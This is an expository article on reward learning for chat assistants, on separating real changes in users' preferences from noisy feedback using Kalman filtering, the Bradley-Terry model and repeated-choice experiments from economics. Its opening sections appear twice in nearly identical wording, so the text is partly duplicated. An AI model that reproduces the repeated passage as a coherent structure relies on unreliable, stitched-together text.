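# Telling Changes in Human Preferences Apart from Noisy Feedback in Reward Learning

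## Why one surprising answer can mean two different things

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that use people's ratings, choices, corrections or demonstrations to fit a function scoring outcomes by how much people want them. Developers use it where nobody can write the scoring function by hand, for instance to train the language models behind chat assistants or to teach robots. People's answers vary over time for two reasons. What a person wants can change, which is called preference drift, or the person can want the same thing as before but answer inconsistently, out of haste or a misreading, which is called feedback noise. A learner should follow the drift and average out the noise, but it observes only the answers, which reflect both.

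Suppose a user of a chat assistant has picked the shorter of two replies almost every time for months, and today picks the longer one. The user may want more detail because of a new job, or may have skimmed both replies and clicked on the wrong one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length carried more weight than any other feature of a reply in the ratings it analysed. In their own words, 12% of participants praised brevity and 32% praised detail. Participants who had asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight when they rated. Requests within the same conversation had no detectable link with its ratings, so a single conversation seems to be a poor guide to a lasting taste.

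Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) use nearly the same example in *PEARL*, a user who at first wants concise answers and later prefers detailed ones. They add that this user still cares about factual accuracy. Drift can change one part of a user's preferences without changing the rest, and most of this section considers only the preference for length.

### What the usual method assumes

The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two outcomes, say two replies to the same prompt, and picks one. A program fits a reward function R to many such picks, and a second stage of training then pushes the assistant towards replies with high reward. The link between reward and pick is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

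P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If two replies have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being picked, and if one reply's reward is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Fitting means searching for the R that makes the recorded picks most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that if R is a weighted sum of features such as length, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the two replies. Fitting can recover only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

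The model allows for inconsistent answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a model of how a noisy or unreliable labeller produces answers. If short replies lead long ones by 2 in the reward of the user who picked the long reply, a hundred comparisons should contain about a dozen long picks even if the user's taste hasn't changed. With a lead of 4, the chance of a long pick in any one comparison is under 2%, but the chance of at least one in a hundred comparisons is over 80%. One long pick after months of short ones is therefore roughly what a constant preference predicts.

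The usual set-up cannot represent a change in preference because R does not vary with time. Suppose a user picks short replies 90% of the time for six months and long replies 90% of the time for the next six, with equally many comparisons in each half. A single R fitted to the whole year would give a difference of zero, which describes a user who has no preference about length and answers at random. Yet the user had a strong and fairly consistent preference in each half. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) write in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that under a stationary model, changes in preference "appear as label noise". Their remedy starts by giving the reward a time index, so that the same pair of replies can have one difference in reward in March and another in September.

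*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often such changes happen. The study followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six of their own preferences before a planned event and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. I would not treat that figure as the rate of preference change, because a participant who rushes through either set of ratings can also move several of them by three points.

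## Why one surprising answer can mean two different things

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that use people's ratings, choices, corrections or demonstrations to fit a function that scores outcomes by how much people want them. Developers use it where nobody can write the scoring function by hand, for instance to train the language models behind chat assistants or to teach robots. People's answers vary over time for two reasons. One is preference drift, where what a person wants changes. The other is feedback noise, where the person wants the same thing as before but answers inconsistently because of haste or a misreading. A learner should follow the drift and average out the noise, but its only evidence is the answers, which mix the two.

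Suppose a user of a chat assistant has picked the shorter of two replies almost every time for months, and today picks the longer one. The user may want more detail because of a new job, or may have skimmed both replies and clicked on the wrong one. Length is a realistic example of a taste. In the ratings behind *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), it carried more weight than any other feature of a reply, and in their own words 12% of participants praised brevity while 32% praised detail. Participants who had asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Such requests had no detectable link with ratings in the same conversation, so a single conversation may be a poor guide to a lasting taste.

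*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses nearly the same example, a user who first wants concise answers and later prefers detailed ones. It adds that such a user still cares about factual accuracy. Drift can change one part of a preference without changing the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, what follows tracks only the preference for length.

### What the usual method assumes

The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two outcomes, say two replies to the same prompt, and picks one. A program fits a reward function R to many such picks, and a further stage of training pushes the assistant towards replies with high reward. The link between reward and pick is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

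P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked, while a reply whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting means finding the R that makes the recorded picks most probable. If R is a weighted sum of features such as length, this is logistic regression on the differences in features between the two replies, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. We can learn only differences in reward from the picks, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

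*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as an account of how a noisy or unreliable labeller produces answers. If short replies lead long ones by 2 in the reward of the user who picked the long reply, a hundred comparisons should contain about a dozen long picks even if the user's taste never changes. With a lead of 4, the chance of a long pick is under 2% per comparison, but the chance of at least one in a hundred comparisons is still over 80%. So one long pick after months of short ones is roughly what we should expect if the user's preference has not changed.

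The usual set-up leaves no room for preferences to change, because R does not depend on time. If the user picks short replies 90% of the time for six months and long replies 90% of the time for the next six, with equally many comparisons in each half, the choices for the whole year split evenly. A single R fitted to them gives short and long replies the same reward, as if the user had no preference about length and answered at random. Yet the user had a strong and fairly consistent preference in each half. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, make the general point that under a fixed reward, changes in preference look like errors in the labels. Their remedy starts by giving the reward a time index, so that the difference in reward between the same two replies can change from March to September.

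Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six of their own preferences before a planned event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these shifts may not reflect changes in preference, because a participant who rushes through the form on either occasion can also move several ratings by three points. The survey data are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the single long pick.

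A learner can't count on users to announce a change, either. Li and colleagues also built a test from six-month histories of simulated users, in which a life event alters a preference and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. All 25 language models they tested chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

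### A hidden preference and an imperfect answer

The simplest model that includes both drift and noise has two equations. Let xₜ be how much more the user wants long replies than short ones at step t, with negative values meaning the user wants short ones. Let yₜ be the user's answer at that step, such as the rating of a long reply minus the rating of a short one.

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ, where the change wₜ has mean zero and variance q

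yₜ = xₜ + eₜ, where the error eₜ has mean zero and variance r

The changes and errors are all independent of one another, and in the standard version they follow a Gaussian distribution. Econometricians call this the local-level model. It is a simple case of a state-space model, in which a hidden quantity moves over time and is observed with error. The answers here are numbers. Choices between two options require some adaptation, which is covered later.

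The drift variance q measures how far the preference tends to wander per step, and the noise variance r measures how far answers scatter around that preference. Engineers call these process noise and measurement noise, and psychologists call them volatility and stochasticity. Every real user lies somewhere between two extremes. If q is zero, the reward is fixed, as is usually assumed, and the best estimate is the plain average of all answers. If r is zero, each answer reports the preference perfectly, so only the latest one counts.

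### One update, step by step

If q and r are known, the best way to track x is the Kalman filter, a rule that revises an estimate after each new answer. Before today's answer the learner holds an estimate m of the user's taste and a variance V for how far off that estimate may be. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, write the update in a form that translates easily into words:

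1. Time has passed and the taste may have moved, so the variance grows from V to V + q. The estimate m stays put, because a move in either direction is equally likely.
2. The answer y arrives. Its difference from the prediction, y − m, is the innovation, or in plain words the surprise.
3. The gain is K = (V + q) / (V + q + r), the fraction of the surprise that the learner will add to its estimate.
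4. The new estimate is m + K(y − m).
5. The answer has taught the learner something, so the variance shrinks to (1 − K)(V + q).

In a numerical example, with units where r = 1, the learner's estimate for the user who picked the long reply is −1, a clear taste for short replies. Today's answer is +2, so the surprise is 3. If this user's tastes move slowly, with q = 0.01, V is about 0.095 for a learner with a long history. Step 1 raises V to 0.105, so the gain is 0.105 / 1.105, or about 0.095. The estimate moves from −1 to −0.71, and the assistant keeps giving short replies. If q = 1 instead, V settles at 0.618 and the gain is also 0.618. The same answer then moves the estimate from −1 to +0.85, and the assistant switches to long replies at once.

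Both responses are optimal for their own user. Nothing in the answer itself differs between the two cases.

### The ratio sets the gain

V came back to the same value after each update in both examples, and this happens for any fixed q and r once the history is long enough. Divide every variance by r and write s = q/r for the drift-to-noise ratio, which econometricians call the signal-to-noise ratio (and often label q, which invites confusion). Let P be the variance just before an answer arrives, again in units of r. Then K = P / (1 + P), and the variance before the next answer is K + s. Once the two are in balance P = K + s, which rearranges to P² − sP − s = 0 and has the positive solution

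P = (s + √(s² + 4s)) / 2, with K = P / (1 + P)

*Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013) gives these formulas as well-known results. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) solves directly for the gain, K = (−s + √(s² + 4s)) / 2. For s = 0.01, P is 0.105 and K is 0.095. For s = 1, P is 1.618 and K is 0.618.

The gain also has a reading as a division of blame. A surprise can come from an error in today's answer, from a change in taste since the last answer, or from an estimate that was already off before today. The model's best guess splits every surprise among them in fixed proportions:

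| Drift-to-noise ratio s | Gain K | Share put down to noise | Share put down to a change since the last answer | Share put down to an estimate already off | Answers until an old one keeps a tenth of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 7 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 38% | 38% | 24% | 2.4 |

At the low ratio, the learner attributes only about 1% of a surprise to a new change in preferences. Most of what it learns is about older drift that earlier answers had not yet revealed.

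The last column uses a measure from Shephard. When the update is repeated, an answer j steps old has weight K(1 − K)^j in the estimate, so weights fall by a constant proportion per step. This is exponential averaging, a forecasting rule that people used before anyone had a model to justify it. Shephard credits the economist John Muth with linking the rule to a model in 1960. Son and colleagues use a similar weighting, multiplying the weight of each past comparison by a discount γ for every step of its age. For numerical answers from the local-level model, a discount of 0.95 is right when K = 0.05, which means s = K² / (1 − K), or about 0.0026. Anyone who sets a discount by hand is therefore assuming, perhaps without realizing it, how fast preferences change relative to the noise.

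The estimate depends only on the ratio of q to r. A user with q = 0.01 and r = 1 and a user with q = 1 and r = 100 require the same gain, K, so a learner given the same answers from either should arrive at the same estimate. But the estimate is less certain for the second user, because the variance that remains after an update is K times r, which is 0.095 for the first user and 9.5 for the second. A learner can therefore make its best guess from the ratio alone, but it needs both q and r to decide when to ask the user a question.

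The gain also takes time to reach its steady value. A learner that starts with no knowledge has a gain of 1 on the first answer, because it has nothing else to go on. With s = 1, the gain falls to 0.625 by the third answer, which is almost its final value. With s = 0.01, it is still 0.13 at the tenth answer and 0.10 at the twentieth. Donker van Heel and Shephard find that convergence is slowest when the ratio is tiny. For a new user with stable tastes, a learner using the steady-state formula would therefore react too little to about the first dozen answers.

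Two crude rules, trusting only the latest answer and averaging the last ten, show how much the right policy depends on the ratio of drift to noise. With noise variance r = 1, the latest answer alone estimates the current taste with a mean squared error of 1, whatever the drift. The average of ten has an error of 0.13 when the drift variance q is 0.01, and 2.95 when q = 1. Averaging is therefore nearly eight times better for the first user and about three times worse for the second. The Kalman filter beats both rules in each case, with errors of 0.095 and 0.618. *LATTE* (2026), a method for forecasting a user's tastes from past sessions, contains a similar result for drift that runs in a straight line for a while. A static average can beat the most recent state when drift is small relative to noise, but it becomes outdated when drift is larger.

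### Why a run of answers can separate them

So far we have treated q and r as known. In practice we have to estimate them, which may not be possible, since increasing either one makes answers vary more.

The size of a single surprise cannot show whether a person's preferences changed or the feedback was noisy. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's learner keeps a running average of its recent errors for each user, and when a new error exceeds that average, it explores more alternatives of the kind it just got wrong. The rule fires in about 40% of interactions, which is far too often for each firing to mark a change of preference, even in experiments with preference shifts built in. The design tolerates false alarms because they lead only to some extra exploration, which fades as predictions improve. When preferences were stable, the method did about as well as a learner that never explores. But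 it still doesn't identify which errors come from a change in preference. *SPRInG* (2026) describes a method for keeping a personal language model up to date, which includes a score for detecting drift. It lists among its limitations that passing noise or an abrupt change of topic can trigger the score, a problem it calls "false drift".

What helps is the next answer, and the ones after it. If the user's taste has moved, the following answers will lean long as well, because the taste stays where it went. If today's pick was a slip, tomorrow's answer has no memory of it. Drift accumulates and noise does not. In the local-level model the average squared gap between two answers n steps apart is

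nq + 2r

Noise adds 2r to the average squared gap between two answers, r for each, however many steps separate them. Drift adds another q for every step. With q = 0.01 and r = 1, the average squared gap is 2.01 for neighbouring answers, nearly all of it from noise, and 3 for answers a hundred steps apart.

Piray and Daw express the same fact through autocorrelation, the correlation between one answer and the one before it. They simulated series with small and large values of the drift variance and the noise variance. Raising either variance made the outcomes more variable, but the autocorrelation rose with the drift variance and fell with the noise variance. They call this the key point that makes it possible to infer both variances from outcomes alone.

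Suppose many users' tastes all start at the same known point, each with q = 0.01 and r = 1. The variance of their fiftieth answers is 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from accumulated drift, and the correlation between the fiftieth and fifty-first answers is 0.33. Quadrupling q to 0.04 doubles the variance to 3 and raises the correlation to 0.66. Raising r to 2.5 instead also doubles the variance, but lowers the correlation to 0.17. These two populations can be easily told apart by comparing consecutive answers, but not by the spread of answers alone.

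*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) puts the same property to practical use. In its setting people score an agent's behaviour in real time, and their standards shift over a session while staying fairly steady over short stretches. The method therefore compares scores only within windows of ten, about five seconds of guidance, and ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale. Over five seconds the drift has hardly had time to add up, so what remains is the behaviour itself plus noise. (The drift there is in how people score, which may or may not be a drift in what they want.)

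For slow drift, though, neighbouring answers carry very little of the evidence. In the local-level model, successive changes between answers have a correlation of −1 / (2 + s), which is negative because an answer that is too high by mistake tends to be followed by a lower one. With s = 1 the correlation is −0.33. With s = 0.01 it is −0.4975, compared with −0.5 for a user whose taste never changes, and that difference is too small to detect in any realistic history from one user. The difference becomes visible only across long gaps, like the 3 against 2 at a hundred steps. A learner that keeps only its last few dozen answers therefore discards most of the evidence that a user is slowly changing.

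The argument also assumes that the error in one answer is independent of the error in the next, which may well be untrue of people. A user may pick twenty short replies in a row only because they are tired and impatient all afternoon. Those errors are correlated, and they will be classified as drift under every formula above.

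## Deciding which changes in answers count as changes in preference

The tired user who picks short replies all afternoon may be making errors, or may want short replies while tired, in which case every pick was accurate. We can learn from the correlations between answers how long a deviation lasts, but not whether the user wanted what they picked. A designer therefore has to decide what the hidden quantity x stands for before estimating how fast it changes.

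One workable definition is that a person's preference has changed if they would now choose differently between the same options, in the same situation, with the same knowledge and instructions. The model needs to represent anything else that changes their answers separately.

### Eight reasons for a different answer

Drift is clearest when a user's goal changes. For example, a user who moves from answering customers' emails to writing technical reports starts to want longer, more detailed replies. But the user may value length only as a means to a good report. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a worked example in which a reward learned from choices that mix means with ends leads to severe misalignment, even if the mixing is slight. A learner that treats length as an end will keep producing long replies after the user has finished the reports.

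New information can change an evaluator's answers without changing their goal. An evaluator who wants secure code may approve a piece of code because they missed a security hole, then reject it a week later after learning of the hole. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses an evaluator who overlooks such a flaw. A learner with an accurate model of how the evaluator's beliefs depend on what they see can sometimes still infer the right reward.

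Answers can also change with the situation. People want food when they are hungry and don't when they are full. We could describe this as two alternating preferences, or as one fixed preference that takes hunger as an input. A forum post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, points out that both descriptions lead to the same behaviour, so calling a reward "fixed" means little by itself.

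However, the choice of description does affect a filter's predictions. Suppose a user wants short replies on weekdays (x = −1) and long ones at weekends (x = +1), and gives one error-free answer a day. A Kalman filter that has a gain of 0.618 and doesn't take the day of the week as an input starts every Saturday with an estimate of −0.99 and every Monday with +0.71, so it predicts the wrong preference on both days. A model with a separate x for weekends can fit the same answers without any drift.

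A situation can also change what people choose without changing what they like. The same post describes a diner who orders the hot pot at a restaurant owned by a mobster they owe money to.

Ratings add the problem of the scale. We can write a rating as

rating = b + a · R(reply, situation, knowledge) + e

where b is the general level of the person's ratings, a is how widely they spread them, and e is the error. A user who has got used to good replies may give a 5 to a reply that would have earned a 6 in January, which is a fall in b. If the user rates two replies in one sitting, b drops out of the difference. A change in a does not.

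Changes in instructions are easier to handle because somebody knows when they happened. If a company tells its raters in June to mark down padding, ratings of long replies will fall at once, although the raters' own tastes may not have changed.

A pool of annotators can change its answers even when no individual annotator does. Suppose the daytime group picks long replies 30% of the time and the evening group 70%. If the evening group's share of the work rises from 20% to 60%, the pool's rate of long picks rises from 38% to 54%. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, give a stylised example with schools. At a school with three after-school options, 30% of parents pick the private centre, against 20% at a school with only two of those options. An extra option shouldn't make an existing one more popular, but the rates differ because different kinds of parents chose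 the two schools.

The standard example of noise is a careless answer, such as a click on the wrong reply. Answers from a user who has no opinion can look the same in the record, but the user could not fix them by paying more attention. A user who sees two replies that differ only in wording may pick the one on the left, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes salient (a constructed preference). Either way, the user had no earlier preference to report wrongly. A learner that treats such answers as careless will overestimate the noise on questions where the user does have a view.

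| Source of the change | Has the preference changed? | Part of the model | Likely mistake if the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Yes | Drift in x, with variance q | Old answers outvote new ones |
| New information | No | Knowledge, as an input to the reward | The learner infers a new goal |
| Changed situation | No | Situation, as an input to the reward | The estimate chases the clock or the calendar |
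| Shifted rating scale | No | Level b and spread a of the ratings | Every reply seems to have got worse |
| Changed instructions | No | A separate reward for each version of the instructions | All raters seem to change their minds at once |
| Changed mix of annotators | Not for any individual | A separate reward for each annotator or group | The learner finds drift that nobody had |
| Carelessness | No | Error e, with variance r | The learner follows slips |
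| No opinion | No | A reward difference near zero, and a "no preference" button | Overestimated noise, or a taste for whatever is on the left |

### Fixed tastes in changing circumstances

Some economists would go further and explain changes in behaviour without assuming that goals change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time, and even as similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, knowledge and skill.

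On their account, people want things like music appreciation, which they produce from goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at listening, so each unit of appreciation takes less time and money to produce. The person then consumes more of it, as people do when the price of a good falls. With heroin, past use instead makes euphoria harder to produce, and if demand for euphoria is inelastic enough, the user takes more heroin while getting less euphoria. Advertising, on this view, changes what people know or think they know about a product.

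They favour this approach because a change of taste can explain any behaviour. Tastes bring "endless degrees of freedom", while prices and incomes lead to predictions that can fail. I think the advice carries over well to reward learning. A designer who uses q to account for all unexplained changes in answers may never find out that the day of the week explained half of them.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they leave out attitudes to risk and delay. A more practical difficulty is that a reward learner can't observe the listener's skill. A skill that grows with exposure can produce the same listening record as a taste that does. The learner has to track a changing quantity in either case, because the proposal moves the change from the reward function to one of its inputs.

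Whether we call a change in answers a change in preference still affects what we should do about it. On Stigler and Becker's account, a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had stopped them from using it. If the drug changed the user's tastes instead, we would have to ask whether the earlier or the later tastes should count.

Their theory also implies that stable answers are weaker evidence of stable preferences than they seem. They explain habit as a way to avoid the effort of gathering information and deciding again. A user may therefore keep picking short replies for some time after longer ones would suit them better.

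### Learning what one likes

A fixed taste does have testable consequences when the person is still discovering it. In an example from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a film viewer tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki compare such people with people whose tastes really change. In their framework, dynamic random utility, people always choose what they currently rate highest, and their choices look random only because an observer can't see the ratings. Data from a single period can't distinguish learning from changing tastes. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, reaches the same conclusion for a model in which people's beliefs about the world also vary.

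Repeated choices can sometimes show that tastes have changed, rather than that people have learned more about a fixed taste. Suppose 20% of consumers pick brand y over brand x, and a month later they face the same pair. If they are only learning about a fixed taste, some of those who picked y must pick it again. A person's current rating of a brand is the average of the ratings they might hold next month, so if they were going to rate x higher whatever they learned, they would already rate x higher today and would not have picked y. In an illustration by Frick and colleagues, 40% of the y buyers pick y again, which is compatible with learning. If none had, some tastes must have changed.

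The test needs a choice between two options. Offered a short, a medium and a long reply, someone who doesn't know whether they like long or short replies may pick the medium one as a compromise, then never pick it from those three again once they find out which they like.

For a reward learner, the test is weaker than it sounds because the framework assumes that people never answer by mistake. If users click on the wrong reply 5% of the time, some will repeat their earlier answers even if everyone's tastes have reversed, so the test can't fail.

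The drift in the local-level model also passes this test. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) gives the general condition for learning about a fixed taste: given what the person knows today, the expected value of any later rating equals today's rating. A random walk meets this condition because its steps average zero.

Learning differs from other drift in that its changes shrink toward zero. Suppose a user's uncertainty about their own taste starts with a variance of 1, and each reply they read is a trial with an error variance of 4. The change in their rating has a variance of 0.2 at the first trial, 0.022 at the tenth and 0.0014 at the fiftieth, and the variances across all trials never total more than 1. A user with a constant q keeps drifting. So a drift variance that shrinks with experience suggests learning, though a user whose life is settling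 down would produce the same pattern. Predictable changes, like hunger before dinner, violate Pramanik's condition and count as part of the situation.

All this assumes that choosing something doesn't change how much a person likes it. The assumption fails for habits, and it may also fail when an assistant changes its users by adapting to them.

When a person is still finding out what they like, how much a reward learner can recover from their choices depends on how it assumes the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a person whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. Guessing that this person's latest choice is the best one works well, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much they like the other options. The paper also considers a person who chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with their estimate of its reward, and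 whose estimates converge on the truth. How often this person chooses each option is enough to recover the whole reward function, up to a constant.

### A standard that moves during a session

*Pref-GUIDE*, the method with the five-second windows, uses data from 50 people who rated agents in three video games, for five or ten minutes per game. It proposes that their standards shift because they reward exploring early on and penalise it later, when they expect the agent to pursue its goal. By the definition above, that could be a shifted scale, a changed preference, or a constant preference that depends on the agent's stage of training. The evidence is a set of plots in which similar stretches of play have very different ratings. The plots don't show when each rating was given, so noise could produce them too.

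Windows are a good remedy if only the level b changes, but they discard most pairs of ratings. Ten ratings every five seconds makes 1,200 in a ten-minute session, which form 719,400 possible pairs. Only 10,755 of these, or 1.5%, are close enough to share a window. The discarded pairs include every comparison between early and late play, so the learner has no direct evidence on whether the evaluator thought the agent was better in minute nine than in minute one. The remaining pairs often compare similar moments, so the noise is large relative to any real difference.

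Windows also don't help if the evaluator's ranking changes. Suppose that in minute two someone prefers exploring to heading for the goal, and in minute eight they prefer the reverse. Both comparisons go into the training data for a single fixed reward function, where they conflict.

The method did better than training on raw ratings in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 evaluators with the best scores on cognitive tests. Performance dropped when the designers removed the windows. With all 50 evaluators, the method did slightly worse than raw ratings in one game, a treasure hunt. I suspect the less consistent evaluators had more noise relative to their drift, and short windows protect only against drift. A variant in which the 50 evaluators' reward models vote on each comparison did better than raw ratings in every game, as we would expect if voting averages out individual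 noise.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Every entry in the table depends on a judgement about when people choose what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behaviour can replace that judgement. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes the person's biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and does what the person does.

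Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help rule out such planners, even if they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the planner. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, such as that the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless, or that they are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do at every moment. A sensible explanation probably takes a longer program, because it has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They support this conjecture with informal arguments. For any sensible explanation, there is also another of nearly the same length in which the person wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

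The user in the earlier example picks short replies for six months and long ones for the next six. Their taste may have changed in July. They may have wanted long replies all along and learned only in July that the short ones left things out. Or they may still want short replies but have been clicking on the wrong ones since an update in July swapped the buttons. The picks fit all three explanations equally well. The local-level model rules out the swapped buttons only because it assumes that errors don't last.

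Autocorrelation isn't enough to identify changes in preference either. Treating lasting variation as preference and passing variation as error is a further assumption, and it is sometimes false. A change in how someone uses a rating scale can last for years even though their preferences haven't changed. Hunger passes within hours, but the change it causes in what someone wants to eat is a real change in preference.

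Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake "normative", and they don't think needing them makes the problem hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. A designer can at least write the assumptions down. For the chat assistant, they might be that errors on different days are independent, that users know what each reply contains, that the layout doesn't affect users' picks, and that users pick what they want more often than not.

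Experiments can test most of that list. The designer can swap the positions of the two replies at random, or tell a random half of users what the short replies leave out. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) applied this kind of design to Stigler and Becker's framework in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They tested whether a randomised change in people's opportunities affected their risk taking, competitiveness and confidence.

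No experiment can test the assumption that users mostly pick what they want, because reversing the reward and the planner together leaves behaviour the same in every possible experiment. Asking users what they want doesn't solve this, because their reports are behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

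## How stable preferences are when economists measure them twice

After deciding what the hidden preference x stands for, a designer still needs a first guess at its drift variance q and noise variance r. Economists and psychologists have for decades asked people the same questions twice, mostly about risk aversion (how much expected money someone gives up to avoid uncertainty) and discounting (how much less a reward is worth to someone if it comes later). These questions differ greatly from those a chat assistant would ask, but the answers at least show what sizes of q and r are plausible.

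Because only drift builds up with time, answers given minutes apart differ mostly through noise, and answers given years apart differ through both.

### The same lottery, minutes apart

In the standard experiment, people choose between two lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities, and the experimenter plays out one of their choices for real money. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, showed people the same 100 pairs on two occasions. In this and many other experiments, people often chose differently when they saw the same pair again.

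*Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) measured how often people make the same choice when they see a pair of lotteries again. Its 155 attentive participants went through the same pairs four times in one session. They chose the same lottery on 80.7% of repeats (the test-retest agreement), excluding three pairs in which one lottery was plainly better. An earlier experiment by Hey used a larger version of the same set and found 89.8% agreement, but it compared only neighbouring rounds.

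If everyone had a fixed preference and the same chance of mistakenly picking the lottery they liked less, 80.7% agreement would mean a mistake in 11% of choices, and 89.8% would mean about 5%. An 11% mistake rate corresponds to a reward difference of 2.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. This is close to the example in the first section, where the user's reward for short replies is 2 higher than for long ones.

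However, the mistakes were not quite independent. Agreement fell as the rounds being compared got further apart, as it would if preferences were drifting, even though the whole experiment fitted into one session. Agreement also rose with practice, but Spicer and colleagues found that practised participants' choices came no closer to maximising expected value or expected utility, and increasingly followed simple rules of thumb. A reward learner might infer from the shrinking noise that people were getting clearer about what they wanted, when they may only have settled on a shortcut.

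Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked whether people give different answers to the same question by mistake. They had 80 students choose between two lotteries in each of ten pairs, and repeated each pair several times without warning, scattered among other questions. Later they told the students that they would repeat questions, and asked seven of the pairs three times in a row. 90% of the students changed their answer on at least one pair when the repeats were scattered, and 71% still did when the repeats were announced and came seconds apart.

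Nearly all the switching happened on four hard pairs, in which neither lottery was clearly better. On an average hard pair, 46% of students gave mixed answers across three scattered repeats. Mixed answers disagree in two of the three possible comparisons, so test-retest agreement was 70%. Agreement on the announced repeats was 73% for hard pairs. On the six other pairs it was 99%. If students deliberately mixed their answers to the same extent in both versions, forgetting and fresh mistakes account for only about 3 of the 30 points of disagreement on hard pairs.

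Most of the students who switched on announced repeats (79%) said in a questionnaire that they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge. Another sign of intent is that 29% of all students paid a small fee at least once to have a computer flip a coin for them. In a follow-up, half the participants switched when the stakes were ten times higher, 34% switched on a single question about delayed payments, and 42% on one about dividing money between people. Agranov and Ortoleva can't rule out that tastes changed between questions, but that seems an unlikely explanation for people who pay for a coin flip. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the basic result and found that switching depends on conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, rather than on task difficulty.

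For a reward learner, this means that r varies between comparisons. A single r fitted to a mixture of easy and hard comparisons will be too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for some of this variation, because it predicts more switching when two rewards are close. But in Agranov and Ortoleva's data, the gap in expected utility explained little of the switching once they controlled for the type of question.

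People also mix their choices deliberately, so noise in their feedback doesn't always mean error. A user who picks the short reply half the time because they like some variety will look like someone who doesn't care about length. An assistant that always gave this user medium-length replies would match their average choice without giving them the variety they like.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

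Averaging helps only with errors that go in both directions. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between a bet with a high chance of a small win and a long shot with a bigger prize, and also name a price for each bet on its own. Of 173 participants, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price in dollars, and more on the odds when they choose.

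If we repeated each question a hundred times, we would have two precise answers that contradict each other. Suppose the format of a question shifts every answer by b. The average of n answers then has a mean squared error of

b² + r/n

With r = 1 and b = 0.5, the error is 1.25 for one answer and 0.26 for a hundred, and another thousand answers barely reduce it. A change of format, like a change of instructions, can also be mistaken for drift.

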